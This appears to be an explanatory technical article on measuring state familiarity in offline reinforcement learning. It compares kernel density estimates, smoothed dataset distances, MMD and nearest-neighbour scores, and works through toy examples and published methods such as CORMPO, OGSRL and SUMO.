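# Measuring state familiarity with density estimates and dataset distances in reinforcement learning

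## What a familiarity score is and where it is used

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state s (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action a (a torque on each joint). The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

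Trial and error is expensive on a real robot and unacceptable on a patient. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a policy from a fixed log of transitions (s, a, r, s′), with no further interaction with the environment during training. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "behaviour policy", written π_β, for whatever collected the log. It can be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several policies.

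The states in the log follow a distribution d_β(s), which depends on where the behaviour policy tends to go. The dataset support is the region where this density is above zero; *LASER* (2026) uses the same definition for any density p, supp(p) = {x : p(x) > 0}. The log holds only a finite number of points, so one can't read the support from it directly and has to estimate the density from those points.

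A familiarity score is a number that measures how well the log covers a state. A high score means the state is familiar if the score is a density, but unfamiliar if it is a distance to the logged data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) state is one that the log covers thinly or not at all, and a threshold on the score determines which states count as OOD.

In a toy dataset, each state is a single number and the log contains 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. A new state of 0.15 lies inside the cluster, so it should be familiar under any sensible score. A state of 1.0 lies in the gap, far from every recorded state. A state of 2.1 is harder to judge because it is close to only one recorded state, 2.0, which may be a rare situation that the behaviour policy really reached or the result of a sensor failure. We can't tell which from these five states alone, and different scores give 2.1 different levels of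 familiarity.

### How an agent leaves its data

The classic account of drift comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions by supervised learning. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits. If the agent always stayed among those states, it would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. But one mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, and then every remaining step may go wrong too. A mistake can happen at any of the T steps with probability ε, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, which gives a bound of T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes rises from one to as many as 100, which is every step of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound and points to problems where the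 number of mistakes does grow quadratically with T. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still explains the problem in much the same way.

Counting mistakes suits discrete actions, but when actions are continuous, a learned policy is nearly always slightly off, and the worst case is worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error during execution can exceed the error on the expert's own states by a factor exponential in the length of the task. This holds for both cloning and offline reinforcement learning, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own, if the expert and the learned policy are both smooth and deterministic. In a simulation of one such system, sending no control signal did better in the long run than every learned policy tested.

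These systems were built to be hard, so an ordinary robot may drift much less. Even in these systems, policies can avoid the large drift if they commit to several actions at a time or choose actions with a randomness that varies from state to state. Plain cloning can also avoid it if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough and the expert's own actions keep the system stable. With wide coverage, a small error tends to lead to a familiar state, one that the data still cover.

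An agent can also start outside its data without making any mistake. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its initial state has 17 dimensions, each drawn from the range −0.1 to 0.1. The standard D4RL benchmark datasets for this robot hold up to a million samples but only 1,000 initial states. Cutting each of the 17 ranges in half makes 2¹⁷ = 131,072 cells, so more than 99% contain no recorded start. A familiarity score should show whether a new start in an empty cell is really unfamiliar or close enough to recorded starts for the policy to work.

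Outside forces can also push an agent into unfamiliar states. In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan show a simulated Walker2d robot being knocked off balance during a test. Its policy, trained with a well-regarded offline method called Conservative Q-Learning, takes unreliable actions in the unseen posture, and the robot falls.

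### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Most early work in the field focused on actions rather than states. Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s. They update it towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where γ discounts later rewards and a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′. The state s′ is familiar because it comes from the log, but the action a′ may not be. If the behaviour policy never tried a′ there, Q(s′, a′) is a guess, and since training favours actions with high values, the policy drifts towards guesses that are too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the action, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate, but offline training has no such correction.

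The natural remedy is to allow only actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in that state, which requires a model of π_β(a|s). This was the field's first heavy use of density models. Batch-Constrained Q-learning, which according to Prudencio and colleagues first drew attention to the field in late 2018, fits a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate actions like those recorded in a given state. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2025) lists two successors that estimate the density of the recorded actions explicitly: SPOT (2022), which uses the same kind of network, and CPED (2023), which uses a more exact one. More recently, *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) builds a policy that stays within the support of the recorded actions by construction, so it needs no penalty.

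A model of π_β(a|s) does not measure how familiar the state s is. If the behaviour policy never visited s, there are no recorded actions to imitate, so the model's output there is extrapolation. The value function also has to extrapolate in such states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Dealing with the Unknown* that training can evaluate unfamiliar actions from familiar states, but that the log contains no rewards for unfamiliar states.

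Constraining a policy's actions only partly keeps it in familiar states. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how unfamiliar actions can lead to unfamiliar states, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that keeping the learned policy near the behaviour policy bounds how far the visited states can shift. Jiang and colleagues say this bound is very loose. In a small grid world from Zhang and colleagues, an agent that starts just outside the data keeps choosing the kind of action the data favour, and each step takes it further away. Constraining actions also doesn't help when a shove or an unlucky start puts the agent in an unfamiliar state. These problems motivate support-seeking methods, which train or steer the policy to stay in states like those in the data, or to return to them.

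### What gets scored

"Familiarity" can attach to four different objects, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

- The state s. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, turn a robot's camera image into a point in three-dimensional space and estimate how densely the demonstrations cover that point.
- The pair (s, a). *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses the average distance from such a pair to its nearest neighbours in the log.
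- The next state together with the action that led to it, (s′, a). Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, fit their density models to this pair.
- The whole transition (s, a, s′). The nearest example is DASP, in which Jiang and colleagues train one model on the features of (s, a) and of s′ together, though the density they are after is that of s′.

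The choice matters because a joint score mixes two questions. The density of a pair factors as

p(s, a) = d_β(s) · π_β(a|s),

so the logarithm of the joint density is the sum of a state term and an action term. A low total can mean a rare state, a rare action in a common state, or some of each. For a penalty that merely discourages all of these, the mixture does no harm. For a method meant to bring a robot back to familiar states, it does, because an odd action in a well-covered state would set off a recovery that nobody needs. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) avoids the problem with two diffusion models, one for actions given the state and one for states.

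Scoring (s′, a) also has a gap, because it ignores the state s that the agent came from. A learned model could therefore predict an impossible jump from s to s′ and still get a good score if s′ and a often occur together in the log. The advantage is that the score directly concerns s′, the state from which the agent has to act next.

### Four uses of the number

One use of a familiarity score is as a penalty during training. Some offline methods learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward, and train the policy on sequences of predicted states, called model rollouts. Rollouts provide much more training data than a small log alone, but prediction errors build up along each one, and maximising reward pushes the policy towards states where the model's predictions are too optimistic. The remedy is to replace the predicted reward r̂ with r̂ − λu, where u grows as the rollout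 becomes less familiar and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tumay and colleagues derive u from the log-likelihood of (s′, a), which is the logarithm of the density that their fitted model assigns to it. Their u is zero when the log-likelihood is above a threshold and approaches one when it is far below.

The score can also be a term in the policy's training objective that favours actions leading to well-covered next states. The policy then learns to return to states the data covers, with no extra mechanism at run time. DASP does this by adding the expected value of log d_β(s′) to the usual reward objective. A familiar state is not necessarily safe, because a log can contain many visits to bad states. Density works as a proxy for safety in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) only because the high-density states there largely coincide with the low-cost ones.

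At run time, a controller can score the current state and use a recovery action when the score is poor. Reichlin and colleagues blend the cloned policy with a recovery motion toward higher density. They map the estimated density to a weight between 0 and 1, give that weight to the policy, and give the rest to the recovery motion. *InFeR* (2025) describes a navigation robot that switches entirely to recovery, backing up or turning away from an unfamiliar scene and asking a person for help if repeated attempts fail. The Latent Policy Barrier, which *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) adapts for robots working near people, corrects the policy's course whenever the encoded current state falls outside the demonstrations.

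The simplest use is an alarm, which warns an operator without changing the policy. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts failure when several consecutive observations are unfamiliar and uncertainty about the next actions is high. Unfamiliarity alone is not a reliable sign of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) criticizes detectors based on dissimilarity because a robot can still perform well in a scene that looks quite unlike its training data.

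A score that works well for one of these uses may work poorly for another, because each depends on different properties of the score. An alarm needs only the right ordering of states and a well-placed threshold. A reward penalty also depends on the size of the score, since too large a penalty teaches the policy to avoid states it could handle. The recovery motion of Reichlin and colleagues depends on the slope of the density away from the data, where the estimated density is nearly flat and is based on the fewest points.

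### Ensembles, and methods that measure nothing

The usual alternative to densities and distances is ensemble disagreement, the spread in predictions among several networks trained separately on the same log. A wider spread suggests a less familiar state. Li and colleagues measure this spread with dynamics models. For a given state, they take the squared deviation of each model's prediction from the ensemble mean and average it over the actions that the policy might take.

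*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) argues for using density instead. A penalty that does not separate lack of data from noise will penalize well-covered states where outcomes are unpredictable, while a density depends on how much data there is. The argument is strongest against penalties built on the variance that each network predicts. It is weaker against the spread of the networks' mean predictions, which Li and colleagues compute, because that spread should shrink with enough data even where outcomes are noisy.

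Some state-correction methods train the policy to return from unfamiliar states without measuring familiarity. SCAS (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to states from the dataset, assumes that the resulting states are unfamiliar, and trains the policy to move from them to familiar states of high value. State Deviation Correction and the inverse-dynamics method of Jiang and colleagues generate unfamiliar states in the same way, using ŝ = s + βε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and β is a small constant.

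On the toy dataset the assumption fails in both directions. With β = 0.05, noise of one standard deviation can move the state from 0.1 to 0.15, which is a familiar state in the middle of the cluster. The unfamiliar state 1.0 lies 14 standard deviations from the nearest recorded state, so the policy would practically never be trained there. The assumption is more plausible for a real robot with many joints, because independent noise on every angle and speed breaks the relations between them and easily produces a posture that the robot never takes. Even then, β determines how far from the data the training states lie, and a hard enough push will move the robot beyond that distance.

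## Kernel density estimates and kernel distances between sets of states

Kernel density estimation is the simplest way to get a density from a log, and it involves no neural network. It stores the logged states and puts a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each of them. The estimated density at a new state x is the average height of the bumps at x:

p̂(x) = 1/(N·hᴰ) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

N is the number of stored states, D is the number of coordinates in each, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps. K is usually a Gaussian, so the contribution of a stored state xᵢ falls off as exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²). Dividing by hᴰ lowers the bumps as they widen, which keeps the total volume under the estimate at 1. Densities can differ by many powers of ten, so most methods compare the logarithm of the density with the threshold.

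In the toy dataset (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0) with h = 0.1, the state 0.15 gets 0.70 from each of its two nearest neighbours, 0.26 from each of the next two and practically nothing from 2.0, for a total of 1.93. The other two states come out very differently depending on h:

| State | Density, h = 0.1 | Log density in nats, h = 0.1 | Density, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (in the cluster) | 1.93 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
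| 1.0 (in the gap) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | −24.7 | 0.179 |
| 2.1 (beside the lone point) | 0.48 | −0.73 | 0.157 |

With the narrow kernel, 2.1 is far more familiar than 1.0. With the wide kernel (h = 0.5), 1.0 is slightly more familiar, because all five bumps have modest height there, while only one bump has any real height at 2.1. Any threshold that flags the gap state, 1.0, under the wide kernel therefore also flags 2.1.

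A common way to choose h is to leave out each logged state in turn and pick the bandwidth that gives the left-out states the highest total log density. In the toy data, when the lone point at 2.0 is left out, its log density is about −145 nats at h = 0.1 and −6.8 nats at h = 0.5, while the wider kernel lowers the log density of each point in the cluster by less than one nat. The total is therefore higher at h = 0.5 because of the lone point, so one odd reading is enough to make the gap look familiar.

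### How much data a density needs

The choice of bandwidth gets harder as states gain coordinates. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, use a standard bound on the error of a kernel estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

h^ζ + √(log(1/δ) / (N·hᴰ)).

The first term is the error from blurring, which shrinks with h. The exponent ζ, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the true density is. The second term is sampling noise, which grows as h shrinks because each bump then covers fewer states. The two terms balance when h is proportional to N^(−1/(2ζ+D)), and the error then falls only as N^(−ζ/(2ζ+D)).

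For ζ = 1, halving the error takes 2^(2+D) times as much data. That is 8 times as much in one dimension, 32,768 times as much for the 13 patient measurements that Yan and colleagues use, and more than 500,000 times as much for a 17-dimensional robot such as HalfCheetah. The increase may be smaller for real logs, because joint angles and vital signs tend to vary together and so fill only a thin part of the space. A poor density estimate can also be good enough for a familiarity score if it ranks states in roughly the right order.

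The exact sum is also slow to compute, because it includes every stored state for each new one. The usual shortcut is to sum over only the nearest neighbours, which works when the more distant bumps contribute almost nothing. It fails if the kernel is wide compared with the distance to the farthest neighbour included. At h = 0.5 in the toy data, keeping only the nearest point cuts the density at 1.0 from 0.179 to 0.060 and barely changes it at 2.1, so the shortcut reverses the ranking again.

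### Kernel penalties in medicine

Medical datasets are often small, so it's natural to penalize treatments that rarely appear in them. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* introduces CORMPO, a method for patients with a small pump that supports a failing heart. Doctors lower the pump level step by step as the heart recovers, and CORMPO learns a policy for this from the records of 379 patients.

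Each state holds 12 signals, including blood pressure and heart rate, at six points over an hour. With the pump level added, the kernel works in 73 dimensions, and it has only about 12,000 training samples. It is Gaussian with a bandwidth of 1, and it averages over the 100 nearest neighbours, which a fast approximate search finds. CORMPO then replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ(τ − log p̂(s, a)),

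where τ is the threshold and λ is the penalty strength, as before. The reward falls if the log density is below τ, and it rises if the log density is above τ. The later method of Tumay and colleagues has no such bonus, since its penalty is zero above the threshold. The bonus has a cost: it can favour keeping a patient in a common condition over moving them to a better but rarer one. It also weakens CORMPO's performance guarantee by up to λ/(1 − γ) times the largest bonus.

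The researchers tested the policies on a simulated patient, a neural network trained on the same kind of records. CORMPO scored 0.687 on a reward for healthy vital signs, compared with 0.557 for the doctors' own decisions and 0.530 for the best competing method. MOPO, which penalizes the uncertainty of its dynamics model, scored 0.373. Replacing the kernel with a normalizing flow, a neural density model, lowered CORMPO's score to 0.516.

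These scores probably overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose its penalty strength on the same simulator they used for the final test. The simulator also tends to overestimate rewards, giving values up to 60% above those in the real records. CORMPO's reward also discouraged abrupt changes in pump level, so the density penalty may not account for the whole gain.

A second experiment bears on the argument that noise can be mistaken for a lack of data when measuring model uncertainty, but not when measuring density. The researchers added random noise to 80% of the transitions in a synthetic dataset. MOPO's reward fell by 10.6%, while CORMPO's fell by less than 0.1%. This fits the argument, but CORMPO used a penalty 16 times as strong on the noisy data as on the clean data, so part of its stability may come from retuning.

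Yan and colleagues turn familiarity into a yes-or-no test, which they call a guardian. In their theory, a polynomial q(s, a) defines the familiar region as q ≤ 1, and they look for the smallest such region that leaves out no more than a chosen share of the logged state-action pairs. This optimization becomes too computationally demanding beyond about 50,000 pairs, so their experiments use a kernel density estimate of (s, a) instead. They use binary search to find a density threshold that a share α of the logged pairs fall below, and treat any pair below it as out-of-distribution. Their proof that the learned region lies inside the data's support applies to the polynomial, so it doesn't cover the guardian they tested.

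Setting the cut-off on the same pairs that carry the kernels can also make it too high, because each pair's own kernel adds to its density. In the toy data at h = 0.1, the recorded state 2.0 has a density of 0.80 with its own kernel and practically zero without it. New states have no kernel of their own, so more than a share α of ordinary new states can fall below the cut-off.

The full method, OGSRL, maximizes reward while limiting how often the policy is expected to leave the region. The data are 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database, and the actions are doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In simulation, the estimated mortality was 1.38% under OGSRL's policy and 6.32% under the doctors' treatment. OGSRL's policy matched 55% of the doctors' decisions. Without the guardian, the same training method produced a policy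 that almost never agreed with the doctors, and its simulated patients were too unstable for a mortality estimate.

The guardian did not help every algorithm. Estimated mortality rose from 4.86% to 5.53% when Yan and colleagues added it to Conservative Q-Learning, and it also rose for a variant of that algorithm. The simulator limits what all of these figures can show, because it predicts a patient's next state from the most similar cases on record. It has little information about patients unlike those in the database, and those are the patients the guardian is meant for. The simulator was also used to train OGSRL's policy.

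### Smoothed distance and its gradient

A recovery controller or a planner needs to know which way to move as well as how unfamiliar a state is. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, start from half the squared distance to the nearest logged point. That function has a kink wherever the nearest point changes, so they use a smooth version:

d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) + C

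C is a constant that keeps the result positive. As σ shrinks towards zero, d_σ² approaches half the ordinary squared distance. The same sum appears in a Gaussian kernel density estimate with bandwidth σ, so d_σ² equals −σ² log p̂ plus a constant. CORMPO's penalty is therefore a smoothed squared distance to the patient records, apart from a constant and the cut-off at 100 neighbours. This may be why it can work in 73 dimensions, where 12,000 samples are far too few to estimate a density accurately but can still give a useful distance.

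The gradient of the smoothed distance has a simple form:

∇d_σ(x)² = x − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

The weights wᵢ are proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) and add up to 1. A step against the gradient moves x towards a weighted average of the logged states, where the nearest states have the largest weights. In the toy data with σ = 0.1, if x starts at 1.0, nearly all the weight is on 0.3, so one full step moves x there. Further steps lead to 0.15, the middle of the cluster, because the four bumps merge into a single peak at this σ.

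Since 0.15 is not a logged state, Suh and colleagues shrink σ as the descent goes on. The gradient is zero wherever the descent stops, so x must equal the weighted average of the logged states there. As σ goes to zero, all the weight moves to the nearest logged state, so x must equal that state. The gradient is also zero exactly halfway between two logged states, but the distance has a peak there, and descent from a random start almost never ends on a peak. From anywhere above 1.15, the descent would end at 2.0, even if a broken sensor produced that reading.

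Taking the logarithm also solves the problem of flat densities far from the data. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the density at 1.0 is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and its slope is almost as small, but the log density rises towards the cluster at 70 nats per unit of distance. The slope of the log density gets steeper further out.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through the whole dataset, so Suh and colleagues train a neural network to predict the gradient of the log density, known as the score. They add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to a logged point x to get x′, then train the network to output −(x′ − x)/σ², which points from x′ back to x. This technique, called score matching, is also used in diffusion models. Learning a density and then differentiating it would be riskier, because a small error of the form α·cos(ωx) changes the density by at most α but can change its slope by as much as αω.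 However, the proof about ending on logged states no longer strictly applies when a network approximates the gradient.

The main alternative is to descend an ensemble's disagreement. Suh and colleagues compare the two on a one-dimensional function that a model must learn from a few points. The ensemble's disagreement had local minima away from the data, where its networks happened to agree, so descent could get stuck at an unfamiliar point. Both measures underestimated the model's true error in places, but distance can be used to bound that error. If the error can't change by more than L per unit of distance, the error at x is at most the error at the nearest logged point plus L times the distance to it. L is unknown in practice, but one can estimate it from pairs of logged points.

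That ensemble had only two members, which makes chance agreement likely. A larger experiment used an ensemble of ten. The task was to steer a dot by choosing fifteen control images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 15,360 numbers. With the learned score as a penalty, the plan's predicted cost was 88 and its actual cost was 125. With ensemble disagreement as the penalty, the planner never found a good plan, and the actual cost was 1,380. With no penalty, the predicted cost was below 1 and the actual cost was 1,862.

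The score-based planner's advantage is less consistent on the standard D4RL robot benchmarks. It beat MOPO, the ensemble-based method, on seven of nine datasets, but plain behaviour cloning beat it on two of the three Walker2d datasets, by 75.3 to 36.2 on one of them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a distance penalty discourages extrapolation even where the networks would have generalized correctly.

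### Comparing sets of states

A policy that acts with some randomness can lead from one state to many possible next states, so it makes sense to compare that whole spread with the data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this for two sets of samples, X and Y:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2·mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ range over X, and y and y′ range over Y. The kernel k measures how similar two states are. A Gaussian kernel is 1 when the states are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. The middle average is proportional to the kernel density of Y averaged over the points of X, so reducing MMD moves the points of X towards regions where Y is dense. The first term keeps them from all collapsing onto the densest spot.

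Suppose Y is {0.1, 0.2} and the bandwidth is 0.1. If X is the same set, MMD² is 0, and if X is {0.3, 0.4}, it is 1.16. For both {1.0, 1.1} and {10, 10.1}, it is 1.61. Once the sets are far apart relative to the bandwidth, moving X has almost no effect on MMD, so MMD doesn't show which way to move X to bring it closer to Y, whereas the log density still does.

State Deviation Correction, from Zhang and colleagues, adds noise to a logged state s to produce ŝ. The policy chooses an action in ŝ, and a learned dynamics model is used to sample four possible next states. Four more are sampled from a conditional variational autoencoder, which predicts the state the behaviour policy would have reached from s. Training raises the policy's expected reward while keeping the average MMD between the two sets below 0.05.

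The comparison is therefore with a model's prediction of what would normally follow s, not with recorded states or the dataset as a whole, so a policy that returned to some other familiar region would still incur the penalty. The measurement is also noisy because each set has only four samples. Two sets of four drawn from the same distribution have an average MMD² of 0.5(1 − κ), where κ is the average similarity of two independent draws. If the limit of 0.05 applies to MMD², even a policy that matched the target distribution perfectly would meet it on average only if κ is at least 0.9, which requires a kernel much wider than the spread of next states.

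In a two-dimensional maze, Zhang and colleagues started test runs slightly outside the area where the logged runs began. Their method reached the goal far more reliably than Conservative Q-Learning, on which it builds. Performance fell when they added too little noise, because the policy never trained on unfamiliar states. It also fell when they added too much, which they attributed to targets too far from the predicted next states to guide the policy. The flat region of MMD would have this effect.

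State Deviation Correction scored higher than Conservative Q-Learning on 12 of 15 D4RL datasets. Some gains were large, such as 101.3 against 62.4 on a HalfCheetah dataset of mixed quality, but many were only a few points. It also scored higher on HalfCheetah, 70.2 against 34.7, when only a tenth of the data came from an expert and the rest from random actions. On similar mixtures for Walker2d, neither method scored consistently higher.

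Later methods keep the noisy states but drop MMD. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) argue in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that returning mechanically to the data is too conservative, since a better action may be available. They train a network to infer which action would lead from the noisy state to the recorded next state, and raise the estimated value of that action. Their method scored 87.8 on a Walker2d dataset where State Deviation Correction scored 30.3, though it was slightly behind on the mixed-quality HalfCheetah data. SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues that aims for high-value states, replaces MMD with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure based on ratios of densities. Both methods changed the target as well as the measure, so their results don't show how much dropping MMD mattered.

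## Nearest-neighbour distances to the dataset

Nearest-neighbour methods fix a number k and measure the distance from a new state to its k-th nearest stored state, so the neighbourhood is small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. Ordinary kernel estimates instead fix the neighbourhood's width and let the number of stored states inside it vary, which smooths the data by the same amount everywhere. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) presents nearest-neighbour methods as one remedy for this weakness.

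### From a distance to a density

Suppose the log holds m states with d coordinates each, and R is the distance from a new state x to its k-th nearest stored state. A ball of radius R around x contains k of the m states, a share of k/m. If the density is nearly constant inside the ball, this share should be close to the density at x times the ball's volume. Dividing by the volume gives the estimate

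p̂(x) = k / (m · c · Rᵈ),

where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. In one dimension the ball is an interval and c is 2; in two dimensions c is π. *Nonparametric Divergence Estimation with Applications to Machine Learning on Distributions* (2012) credits this estimator to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965). Treating the density as constant causes a relative error that shrinks with R² if the density is smooth enough, according to a bound in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (2020).

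Taking logarithms gives

log p̂(x) = log(k / (m·c)) − d · log R.

Only R varies from state to state, so log R is an unfamiliarity score that ranks states in exactly the reverse order of the estimated density. R itself gives the same ranking, so the logarithm matters only when a method uses the size of the score, as a reward penalty does.

The estimate is not a true probability density, because it falls off so slowly far from the data that its integral is infinite instead of 1. With k = 1, it is also infinite at every stored state, because R is zero there. Neither property affects the ranking of new states, but the second means that any stored state counts as perfectly familiar, even if it is a faulty reading.

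### How many neighbours to use

In the toy dataset (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0), k has much the same effect as the kernel's bandwidth:

| State | Distance to 1st neighbour | Density, k = 1 | Distance to 2nd neighbour | Density, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (in the cluster) | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 (in the gap) | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 (beside the lone point) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.11 |

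With k = 1, the single reading at 2.0 is enough to make 2.1 familiar, but with k = 2, 2.1 is less familiar than the gap. In general, a region needs k nearby log entries to count as familiar. A large k protects against stray readings, but it also makes a real situation look unfamiliar if the behaviour policy reached it fewer than k times. The protection is weaker when the log records consecutive moments, because one strange episode can leave dozens of entries close together.

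Using more neighbours also reduces the variance of the estimate, and *Optimal Recovery of Local Truth* notes that k must grow with the dataset to control it. The share of the true distribution that falls inside the ball varies from one dataset to another by roughly 1/√k of its average, which is 100% for k = 1 and 32% for k = 10. But a larger k also widens the ball, which blurs the estimate.

How much the choice of k affects the distance depends on the number of dimensions. Where the density is constant, a ball that reaches the tenth neighbour has about ten times the volume of one that reaches the first. Its radius is about ten times as large in one dimension, but only 10^(1/40) ≈ 1.06 times as large in 40 dimensions. If the data really fill 40 dimensions, the choice of k should therefore hardly matter.

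### SUMO: scoring predicted transitions

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, use the distance to judge the transitions in model rollouts. SUMO joins the state s, the action a and the predicted next state s′ into one vector, which for HalfCheetah has 17 + 6 + 17 = 40 numbers, and searches the log for the nearest vector of the same kind. The score is

u(s, a, s′) = log(distance + 1).

Adding 1 keeps the score u from going below zero. It also makes u almost proportional to the distance close to the data, and u grows like a logarithm only further out.

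Qiao and colleagues derive the score from the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the dataset, which is the average of −log p over predicted transitions, where p is the data density. They replace p with the nearest-neighbour estimate and apply the formula to a single transition, which gives log R plus constants. The derivation starts from the density of s′ given s and a, but the distance is measured between joined vectors of s, a and s′, so it reflects their joint density. A correct prediction from a rarely visited state therefore also gets a high score.

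The researchers add SUMO to two existing model-based methods, MOPO and MOReL. In MOPO, it replaces the ensemble's uncertainty as the reward penalty. They rescale u so that its largest value equals the largest possible reward, then subtract it from the reward with a weight of λ = 1. A single transition with an extremely high u can therefore shrink the penalty on all the others. In MOReL, they end a rollout at the first transition whose SUMO score exceeds a cut-off, and they call this version AMOReL.

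The SUMO paper compares SUMO with ensemble scores using a policy trained inside the learned model with no penalty, so that it would wander away from the data. For each of 15 D4RL datasets, the policy ran in the model for 100 steps from each of 100 logged states, which gave 10,000 predicted transitions. Each state and action was then replayed in the real simulator to measure how far the predicted next state was from the true one. A good score should be high where this error is large.

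Averaged over the 15 datasets, the rank correlation between score and error was 0.83 for SUMO, 0.71 for the largest difference between any two networks' predictions, and 0.70 for the largest variance that any network predicted. SUMO had the highest correlation on 11 of the datasets.

Much of this advantage seems to come from including s′. On six of the datasets, the researchers also tried the distance for (s, a) alone, and the average correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The two ensemble scores, which also depend only on s and a, had average correlations of about 0.70 and 0.69 on the same six. So the experiment shows that a distance can detect some errors directly from the predicted outcome, but not that distance is better than disagreement at measuring how familiar a state and action are.

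Varying k had little effect, as expected from the argument about 40 dimensions. The average correlation was 0.83 with one neighbour, 0.82 with five and 0.81 with ten.

Policies also improved on average. D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert:

| Base method | Average score with its own uncertainty estimate | With SUMO | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 59.7 | 69.3 | 11 of 15 |
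| AMOReL | 72.2 | 80.3 | 10 of 15 |
| MOReL | 70.7 | 75.1 | 10 of 15 |
| MOBILE | 85.6 | 88.2 | 9 of 15 |

The gain was smallest for MOBILE, the strongest base method. On a harder set of six maze tasks, MOPO and AMOReL scored zero without SUMO and averaged 9.2 and 3.3 with it.

### The cut-off for rollouts

SUMO sets its cut-off from the log itself. For each logged transition, it finds the distance to the nearest other logged transition. It then takes the largest score among them and multiplies it by a coefficient α:

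cut-off = α · max log(distance + 1).

The four toy states in the cluster each have a neighbour 0.1 away, while the lone point, 2.0, is 1.7 from its nearest neighbour. With k = 1 and α = 1, the lone point sets the cut-off at 1.7. The gap state 1.0, at distance 0.7, passes, and so does every other state between −1.7 and 3.7. Without the lone point, the cut-off would be 0.1.

Because α multiplies the logarithm, it acts as a power on the distance. If the largest distance in the logged data is R_max, rollouts can continue up to a cut-off distance of (R_max + 1)^α − 1. The experiments used α = 5, which gives a cut-off of 2.7⁵ − 1 ≈ 142 on the toy data. Removing the lone point lowers the cut-off by a factor of more than 200, to 1.1⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.61, and SUMO would then reject the gap state.

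Qiao and colleagues tried α values of 1, 5 and 10 on one HalfCheetah dataset, and 5 worked best. Since 10 did worse, some rollouts probably reach the cut-off at α = 5, unless the difference was chance.

Rare states are normal in these datasets, so the maximum distance is an unreliable threshold. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measured ensemble disagreement on logged state-action pairs and found that most datasets have a long tail of pairs with high disagreement. If distances have a similar tail, the maximum depends on the most unusual entry in the log and reveals little about the rest. Most other threshold rules use a quantile instead.

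### Distances in value functions, policies and plans

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses the distance to lower the estimated values of unfamiliar state-action pairs. It trains several networks to predict a range of possible future rewards for a state and action. When it updates them towards the value of the next pair (s′, a′), it pools all the predicted values and discards the highest. The number discarded rises with the logarithm of the distance from (s′, a′) to its k-th nearest pair in the dataset. Because s′ comes from the dataset, the distance mainly reflects how unusual the action a′ is.

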